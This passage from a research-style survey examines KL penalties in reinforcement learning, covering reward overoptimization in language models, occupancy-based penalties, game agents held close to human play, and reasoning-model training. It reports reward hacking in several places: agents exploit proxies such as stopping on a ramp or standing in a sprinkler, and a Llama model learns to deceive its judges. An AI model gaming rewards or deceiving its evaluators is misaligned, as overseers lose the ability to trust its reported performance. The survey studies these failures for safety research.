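Even the largest of these coefficients is a weak penalty. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard deviation of one. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty then multiplies the probability of an answer, relative to one whose reward is one standard deviation lower, by about 22,000. The rescaling also magnifies small differences in reward once the eight answers are similar. The experiment therefore shows that KL coefficients in this range do not prevent reward hacking, but a larger one might.

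Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tried a wider range in *Correlated Proxies*. In one experiment, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model against a 70-million-parameter proxy and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. The reference model scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty ended at 9.16. The table shows the median over five runs for several KL coefficients.

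| KL coefficient | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 |

The KL penalty clearly helped here, since it prevented a collapse. However, only two of the six coefficients beat the reference model, and by less than half a point. At the best coefficient, GPT-4o mini preferred the policy's answers to the reference model's 51.5% of the time in the median run, but one of the five runs still hacked the reward and won only 12% of comparisons. A chi-squared penalty beat the reference model over a hundredfold range of coefficients, with win rates between 52% and 54%.

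These results are compatible with the early-stopping account. A policy that trains for a fixed time without a penalty goes far past the peak in true reward. A strong enough penalty stops it near the peak, and a very strong one keeps it at the start. Developers who cannot measure the true reward have to guess which coefficient between these extremes is useful.

### Preference training without a reward model

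DPO and similar methods derive their objectives from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They learn directly from preference pairs, so they have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods at seven KL coefficients each. Their gold score was GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over a human-written one.

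The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. With loose KL budgets, performance peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers.

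The objective leaves much of the policy unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives these two answers. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that puts nearly everything on the third answer, which is not in the data, and splits the rest evenly between the first two. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. The KL penalty built into the formula does not prevent this, because training computes the likelihood ratio only on answers in the dataset, not on the policy's own outputs.

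They also measured how much of the change in an answer's likelihood its length could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred answers. A model under a tight budget can therefore learn a crude habit instead of better answers, as the Mixtral teacher did when it learned to say nothing.

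### Why quality falls when the errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues found that reward scores on ordinary text looked roughly light-tailed, and proved that independent light-tailed errors do not make optimization self-defeating. Gao and colleagues derived a similar result for independent normal noise, showing that such noise slows the rise in true reward but cannot make it fall.

Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that there was another cause. They think the main one is that the proxy's features relate differently to quality outside its training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any the labelers saw, where extra length no longer improves quality. They had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

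A small example shows that this can happen with light tails. Let L be the length of an answer in standard deviations above the reference model's average, and suppose it is normally distributed. The proxy reward is L, and true quality is L − 0.25·(L² − 1), so slightly longer answers are better and very long ones are much worse. Proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.94 on the reference model's answers. The error, 0.25·(L² − 1), has a roughly exponential tail, which counts as light.

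The best policy under a KL penalty shifts the whole length distribution up by some amount m. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model is m²/2, and average quality changes by m − 0.25·m².

| Increase in length, m | KL divergence (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | +6 | −3 |

Since m = √2·d, the change in quality is d·(√2 − 0.5·d), which has the same form as Gao's formula for best-of-n. Quality falls because the error depends on the same feature that determines quality, so the answers with the largest errors are too long to be good. The tail of the error contributes little to this fall.

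In this example, the shift m equals one divided by the KL coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 stops the policy exactly at the peak. A coefficient of 0.1 lets the KL divergence reach 50 nats and lowers quality by 15 points. The right coefficient depends on how sharply quality falls for very long answers, which is hard to estimate because the reference model writes few of them.

### Agents that act over many steps

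An agent's actions change the situations it meets later, so a series of slightly unusual actions can lead to situations the reference policy never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump. The policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference would at each step, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measure, which is the share of time that an agent spends in each situation and taking each action there. For a situation s and an action a,

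μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t, the indicator 1(…) is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one that gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for each pair.

Suppose an agent in a good state can slip at any step into a bad state and never return. The reference policy slips with 1% probability per step, and the new policy with 2%. The KL divergence between their choices at each step is only 0.004 nats, but with γ = 0.99, the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. *Correlated Proxies* uses a similar construction to prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any choice of divergence and scaling, there is an environment in which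 some policy improves the penalized proxy reward while true reward falls.

As with tokens, the total divergence is more informative than the average. An environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the total limits how much the distribution of situations can have changed. In the example, the total is about 0.2 nats.

For a language model that writes a single reply, the two kinds of KL penalty are equivalent, because the situation is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text. The difference matters when a model works with files, tools or people, because many different transcripts can leave the outside world in the same state.

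The theoretical case for penalizing occupancy rests on a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gains one standard deviation, a χ² of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. At a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. In some environments, no policy can raise the bound above zero.

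Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a small network to tell the situations the policy visits from those the reference visits, and use its output as an estimate of the log likelihood ratio. They tested penalties based on KL and on chi-squared divergence, applied either to action probabilities or to occupancy, in five environments:

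- **Traffic:** The policy controls some of the cars near a highway on-ramp. The true reward favors short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the ramp forever, which sped up the highway and trapped everyone behind it.
- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated epidemic. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward measures risk to the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
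- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears watered.
- **Chat:** This is the language model experiment described above.

The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one based only on situations and one based on both situations and actions.

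| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
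| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every kind of penalty prevented the collapse, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions. In the pandemic and glucose environments, however, penalties on actions only brought the policy back to about the reference level, while penalties on occupancy let it improve on the reference. Changing the measure of closeness thus considerably eased the conflict between staying close and doing better. In the pandemic environment, a policy trained directly on the true reward still did far better, at −2.65.

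The results make all the penalties look better than they are, because the researchers picked the best coefficient by looking at the true reward. The wrong coefficient can greatly reduce that reward. In the traffic environment, a coefficient of 0.00025 for KL on actions gave a true reward of −1.33, while 0.0001 gave −45.72.

### What a gold model can miss

The gold model also makes errors. On the riddle about holes and water, it gave its highest score in the published sample, 0.55, to an answer about potholes rather than to the sponge. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model built on Llama-3.1-8B matched human choices on 75.2% of held-out comparisons, which is a typical accuracy. Some of the mismatches may reflect disagreement among people.

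Gold and proxy models often have similar designs and training data, so they may share errors. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score goes up as quality goes down. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among their limitations. They also list the gap between what labelers choose and what they want, which a synthetic labeler cannot reproduce.

Strong optimization can also exploit the gold model itself. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their chat model on the gold score because they found that it, too, could be hacked. Liu and colleagues did not train on the gold score either, but their policies still earned high grades from the gold judge when the proxies reasoned before grading. The gold reward alone would have suggested success, but reading the outputs revealed that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive both judges.

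Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could. The policies in all these language experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results give little evidence about how a much more capable model would use the same KL budget.

The experiments measure average quality over a limited set of test prompts (1,000 in Liu and colleagues' work), so they reveal little about rare harmful outputs. The gold score also does not measure how unfamiliar an output is, since a bizarre plan and an overly long summary can both score low.

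## Game-playing systems held close to human play

The language experiments with gold rewards used short replies, so they don't show one drawback of the KL penalty. A KL budget that leaves plenty of room for improvement on a short task can leave almost none on a long one. Games are well suited to studying this problem because researchers can measure playing strength exactly and train models to imitate millions of recorded human games.

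### The price of success on long tasks

By the limit on rare events, a policy that always completes a task must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the reference model, where p is the probability that the reference model completes the task. If the task has n steps and the reference model gets each one right with probability s, regardless of the earlier steps, this minimum is n·ln(1/s) nats. The table lists the values.

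| Reference model's success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 69 | 693 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can always complete ten steps that the reference model gets right half the time, although the reference model completes all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. For 1,000 such steps, the bound on rare events caps the policy's success rate at 1.5%. Ten nats are enough to guarantee success on about 14 of the steps, and each of the other 986 still succeeds only half the time.

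The KL divergence needed to succeed reliably falls quickly as the reference model improves. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, and 10 nats of KL divergence are enough to make success nearly certain. Real tasks often require even less, since an agent can notice a mistake and correct it.

A penalty with a fixed coefficient has the same problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, finishing the 1,000 coin-flip steps half the time requires a β as low as 0.0014. At that β, a faulty check that gives the same reward to a bad short reply can raise the odds of that reply by a factor of e^693, so in practice the penalty no longer restrains short outputs.

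Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to a reference model imposes a limit. They claim their approach can reach "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not the best performance possible. How much ability is lost depends on how often the reference model already takes the right step, which cannot be determined by calculation alone.

### AlphaStar and the problem of exploration

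Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues presented AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). A player chooses among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. The only basic reward is the result at the end.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The imitation policy alone rated above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then started from this policy and rewarded wins against a league of other agents, with a continuing KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The designers also sampled strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following them.

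The KL penalty was kept to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. For example, suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. Building air units and using them badly makes it lose more often, so training discourages the attempt, and random variation will almost never produce the thousands of precise steps that make air units worthwhile. People have already found those steps, and the penalty keeps them in the policy's repertoire.

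To measure the value of human data, the team compared agents in a simplified setting with one map and one matchup. It rated them on an Elo scale, where stronger players score higher and a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
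| The same with the penalty and the human strategy samples | 1,540 |

Starting training from the imitation policy added only 84 points over imitation alone, while the KL penalty added another 380. The agent trained without human data scored below the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. In this setting, keeping the policy close to human play made it stronger. After 44 days of training, the full system was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

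AlphaStar's play was still unusual under the penalty. In DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the professional player Diego Schwimer credits the agent with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". Another professional, Dario Wünsch, felt that its control stayed within what a person could theoretically achieve. DeepMind selected these comments, and Wünsch was one of the paper's authors. The penalty may also have suppressed some inhuman behavior. The interface let AlphaStar select units in ways people cannot easily match, but Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit this, which they attribute to what it had learned from people.

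### Stronger play without an anchor

DeepMind thought in 2019 that a system without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies in StarCraft. Researchers later found ways to overcome this exploration problem in other games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random initialization for a smaller real-time strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's hidden base. An untrained policy almost never found the opposing base, so the researchers at first placed the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent that started by copying expert games had reached only the top 25, though the two systems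 differed in many other ways.

The board game Stratego was also difficult for AI for years because players hide the identities of their pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game, beat the game's most decorated human player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength in chess and Go without being held close to human play.

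DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver recalls that during 40 days of training the system rediscovered corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and later dropped some of them in favor of its own. Top players now study the replacements. A strong penalty for leaving human play would have pushed against them, however good they were, and might have prevented them.

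The earlier AlphaGo used human games to train a policy that guided its search. It still played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, a fifth-line move of a kind that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line. One such move adds little KL divergence from human play. If a model of human play gave a move one chance in 10,000, always playing it would add 9.2 nats, and a whole game of such moves would add hundreds.

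### Search that predicts people better than imitation does

An imitation policy can be weaker than the people it imitates. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) cite Maia, a set of chess models trained on about 10 million online games at each of several skill levels. The strongest model imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of Elo points below them. The researchers asked whether search could recover the missing strength without losing the human style.

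The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and favors moves that have led to good positions or to which a prior policy assigns high probability. Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximizes expected value under a KL penalty toward the prior. The penalty weakens as a constant in the search gets smaller. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly.

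| Imitation model | No search | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Policies with a moderate anchor predicted human play slightly better than the imitation model did, and some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the raw imitation model. Prediction got worse with a weaker anchor. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, so adding a little planning to an imitation model makes it more like them. A policy can therefore become more human-like as it first moves away from the reference model, because that model only approximates human play. However, no person played against these agents.

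The same researchers then turned to Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. All players move at once, and they usually need one another's support to advance. In the no-press version they cannot exchange messages, so they have to read intentions from moves. The new algorithm, piKL, gives each player the utility

u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ),

where u is the expected score, τ is a policy that imitates human play (the anchor policy), and λ is the penalty coefficient, called β in the language setting. Players settle into an equilibrium of this modified game. As in the language setting, the resulting policy is proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score of action a against the other players.

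Scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the anchor, but one adds 0.01 to the final score. The agent favors that action by a factor of 1.1 at λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.001. The same change in λ raises the paper's bound on the KL divergence in each turn from 10 nats to 1,000, which allows almost anything.

With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and still predicted human orders about 6% better. Even the search without a penalty was partly limited to human play, because it chose among at most 30 actions that were likely under the imitation model, so the comparison understates how far a completely free agent might drift.

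### Diplomacy against human players

Self-play alone works poorly in games that need cooperation, because agents can settle on conventions that people do not share. DORA, an agent trained from scratch, was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but played the seven-player game badly with anyone except copies of itself.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the anchored search to self-play training and named the result Diplodocus. The algorithm draws λ from a range instead of using one value for everyone, to represent both players who closely follow human habits and players who mostly pursue the best score. Diplodocus models the other players as this mixed population, but after the opening turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that value, an action worth one percentage point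 more is favored by a factor of e^100, so the anchor does little to restrain the agent's choice among its 30 candidate actions. It mainly helps the agent predict people and learn what positions are worth when people play them.

The team entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people, and all players were anonymous. With seven players per game, an equal share of the score is 14.3%.

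| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with λ from 0.01 to 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The Elo ranking includes the agents. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus outplays the best people, or even that it is clearly better than BRBot. The gap between the anchored agents and DORA is much larger than these margins.

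Starting from human play was not enough to preserve it. An agent that began self-play from the imitation policy but had no anchor became worse at predicting human moves as training continued, while Diplodocus-High kept its predictions accurate and improved its score. In tests against other programs, the unanchored agent scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak. The third found it very human-like but also noticed moves they would not expect from a person, which were stronger than a person's. Play that is human-like overall can apparently still include moves that people would not make.

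### Driving with half an hour of human data

Later researchers have used models of human behavior as anchors in simulated driving, where success also depends on shared conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) combined self-play with a KL penalty toward a policy that imitates human drivers, and *SPACeR* (2025) used a larger pretrained model of human driving as the anchor.

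Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data the anchor needs. Their reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It did not penalize driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human data, the anchored policies caused collisions in 0.6% to 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The anchored agents also far outperformed their anchors. Only 2% of their collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for the unanchored agents. The anchored agents kept more distance and took 64 steps on average to finish, against 38 for the unanchored ones, which rushed because the reward favored early arrival.

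The other vehicles in these tests replayed recorded human trajectories and could not react to the agent. On the 200 most difficult scenarios, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Cornelisse and colleagues penalized KL(τ‖π), where τ is the human anchor, and the tree search in chess and Go uses the same direction. The pretraining objective does too, but the penalty in piKL and in language models runs the other way. KL(τ‖π) hardly penalizes a policy for adding something people never do. If the policy does so 10% of the time, the penalty is about 0.11 nats. The driving results are therefore good evidence that an anchor preserves human habits, but only weak evidence about whether it keeps a policy from adding inhuman ones.

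### Exact rewards and closed rules

In chess, Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy, the true reward is the result of the game, so a policy has no error in the reward to exploit. These systems therefore test how much ability a policy loses by staying close to human play, but they provide little evidence about how well that closeness protects against a faulty reward. Driving more closely resembles the language setting, since reaching a destination without a crash is only part of what people want from a driver, and the anchor supplied some of the rest.

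The rules also limit the consequences of a move. In Diplomacy, every available action is legal, and the worst one loses a game. A language agent with access to files, money or other people has no such limit, so a very rare action may matter much more than you would expect from its frequency.

Average measures of human-likeness can miss a move that nobody would consider, even if that move decides the game. If a player makes 40 moves, replacing one with such a move lowers the rate of agreement with human moves by at most 2.5 percentage points.

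## Reasoning models trained with and without the penalty

AlphaStar and Diplodocus kept a KL penalty toward human play throughout training, but developers of reasoning models often leave the penalty out. They reward these models through automatic checks.

### Why automatic checks weaken the case for a penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer −1. It used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check with very few errors.

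RLHF keeps the model near the reference model largely because the reward model learned only from text like the reference model's. A program that checks a whole-number answer against the correct one works equally well however strange the reasoning before the answer was. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and that this is why the KL penalty now plays a smaller role.

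*DAPO* drops the penalty for a different reason. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model that learns to reason at length can move a long way from it, so the restriction is "not necessary". This states the developers' aim but is not evidence that removing the penalty helped. The recipe raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. The paper divides this gain among five changes to GRPO, the standard algorithm, and removing the KL term is not one of them.

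Whole-number answers are also the easiest to check. For *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. A stronger language model audited the tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to require a correct solution and that 10.9% gave away the answer at the start. The researchers had it repair the faulty tasks before training. Without such repairs, a model can be rewarded for wrong solutions, so the old reason for keeping it close to its pretrained behavior applies again.

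### What developers disclose

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents. The team behind GLM-5, an open model, removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also worked on Tmax, a recipe for command-line agents. Its developers tried a small penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the coefficient to zero. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another such recipe, also sets it to zero.

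Lambert shows one such run, in which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trained on verifiable rewards without a penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers the run healthy.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. *DAPO* complained in 2025 that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 both left out key training details, although DeepSeek releases its models openly. So far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not said whether they penalize their current reasoning models for diverging from a reference model, or how far those models have moved from pretraining. Anyone who expects a KL penalty to keep these models' outputs familiar is assuming, without public confirmation, that they were trained with one.

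### A limit on each update is not a limit on distance

Regularization has returned in the training of agents that use tools, but it now limits how far the policy drifts from the one that generated the samples, rather than from the pretrained model. One program runs the agent through long sessions, often of more than 20 turns, while another updates the policy. By the time a session ends, the policy may have changed, so the samples no longer represent it. Small numerical differences between the two programs add to the mismatch. Lambert regards this drift as the main cause of failure in agent training. In Tmax, the instabilities were absent below 5 turns and grew beyond 10.

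Clipping is the older safeguard against large updates. After each round of sampling, the algorithm stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction, usually 20% in either direction, from its value in the sampling policy. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% because a token with a probability of 1% could otherwise rise only to 1.2% in a round, which kept unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely.

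The next round starts from the new policy, so the limits compound. At 28% a round, a token that the starting model picks once in a hundred times can become nearly certain after 19 rounds, and one that it picks once in a million times can do so after 56. Tmax runs last 500 steps. When small changes all push in the same direction, the total KL divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 rounds of 0.001 nat each can add up to about 10 nats. Unrelated changes would add up to only about 0.1 nat, but reward usually pushes in a consistent direction. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) argue in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that RLHF adds a KL penalty to clipping because, after enough rounds, a clipped policy can still reach a region where it hacks the reward.

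*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) replaces clipping with a method that Tmax also adopted. The method ignores a token in the update when its probability under the policy differs too much, in absolute terms, from its probability under the sampling policy. Clipping relies on the ratio of these probabilities, which is erratic for rare tokens. A token that rises from 0.01% to 0.05% becomes five times as likely, although the two policies barely differ on it. However, the new rule protects less against unfamiliar outputs. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a token's probability could rise from one in a million to almost 10% before the rule took effect.

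Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on the solutions to a new task that lie closest to the original model, according to research by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert cites. It learns from the policy's own samples, so it mostly strengthens what the policy already does. A model's divergence from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot, with an R² of 0.96. This research is the best argument that some of the penalty's effect remains without the penalty. But it measured KL(π₀‖π), which rises when a model loses old behaviors and hardly changes when it gains new ones.

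### What changes when developers remove the penalty

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison in *CARE-RFT*. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a KL coefficient of either 0 or 0.04. They measured the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers was correct, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. The table gives the results for GRPO and for a modified penalty.

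| Model | Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (base model) | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| 3B | No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| 3B | KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| 3B | Modified penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B | None (base model) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| 7B | No penalty | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| 7B | KL penalty | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
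| 7B | Modified penalty | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

Two other training algorithms gave the same pattern. Across all six comparisons, models trained with the KL penalty kept 46% to 64% of the gain on MATH. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed within about 2 points of the base model's, while accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points without the penalty.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to how RLVR assigns credit. One reward applies to every token in an answer, so a correct result reinforces any flawed steps that led to it, and a wrong result suppresses any sound ones. When they trained the 3B model only on its wrong answers, its MATH score fell from 41% to 29% without the penalty, but only to 40% with it. The penalty gives each token its own signal, which protects knowledge the reward doesn't measure.

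The formula for the best policy implies that 0.04 is a weak coefficient. With GRPO's rescaled rewards, the odds of choosing one answer over another that scores one standard deviation lower could grow by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion. Yet the penalty removed about half of the gain. These runs must have stopped far from the optimum, where even a small penalty can noticeably slow the policy's change. The formula therefore understates the penalty's effect in a run of ordinary length and is a better guide to where a much longer run would end.

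The modified penalty measures the policy's divergence from a mixture of 80% policy and 20% reference model, which can never exceed ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nat, per token. If the policy always picks a token that the reference model picks once in a million times, the ordinary KL divergence at that position is 13.8 nats, and the modified one is 0.22. The modified penalty preserved calibration and factual accuracy almost as well as the ordinary one, and at 7B it gave slightly better calibration. A penalty can therefore preserve what a model knows without heavily penalizing unlikely tokens, so evidence that it preserves knowledge doesn't show that it keeps outputs familiar.

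Training on images and text shows a similar conflict. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math and science questions with pictures. The model learned faster without the penalty. It scored 64.1% on MathVista, a visual math test, compared with 60.5% with the penalty and 57.8% before training. On MathVerse, a second test, the scores in the same order were 38.9%, 37.5% and 35.0%. But later in training, the unpenalized model declined on MathVista while the penalized one kept improving. The penalized model was also consistently better on general benchmarks.

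Hong and colleagues then weakened the penalty only for correct answers to hard questions. A correct answer got about 29% of the normal penalty if it was the only one right among eight samples, and 74% if half were right. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1%, better than with either a full penalty or none. The penalty seems to hurt performance mostly by discouraging rare correct answers that the reference model makes unlikely, and this method helps by weakening the penalty on them. It therefore restrains improbable outputs least where the reward most favors them.

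*GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives another reason to keep the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.005 instead of zero, 7-billion-parameter models kept more variety in their choices, and their offline test scores better predicted their success on live tasks. This is a modest version of the safety argument, since developers can more easily anticipate a policy's behavior if it stays where their tests are informative.

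In training on code, the source of the reward mattered more than the penalty. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for its own confidence instead of checking its programs. With one such reward and no penalty, the model solved 15.2% of test problems at its best and 9.3% by step 200, while its replies shrank from about 7,350 tokens to about 600. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, it still solved 13.0% at step 80, with replies of about 1,460 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the penalty's benefit because the penalized run stopped earlier. Across four confidence rewards, the penalized runs finished higher in three cases and lower in one, and the replies became short in all four. When the model was rewarded for passing tests, training without a penalty did not collapse. Replies stayed above 5,000 tokens,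 and accuracy ended at about 15%.

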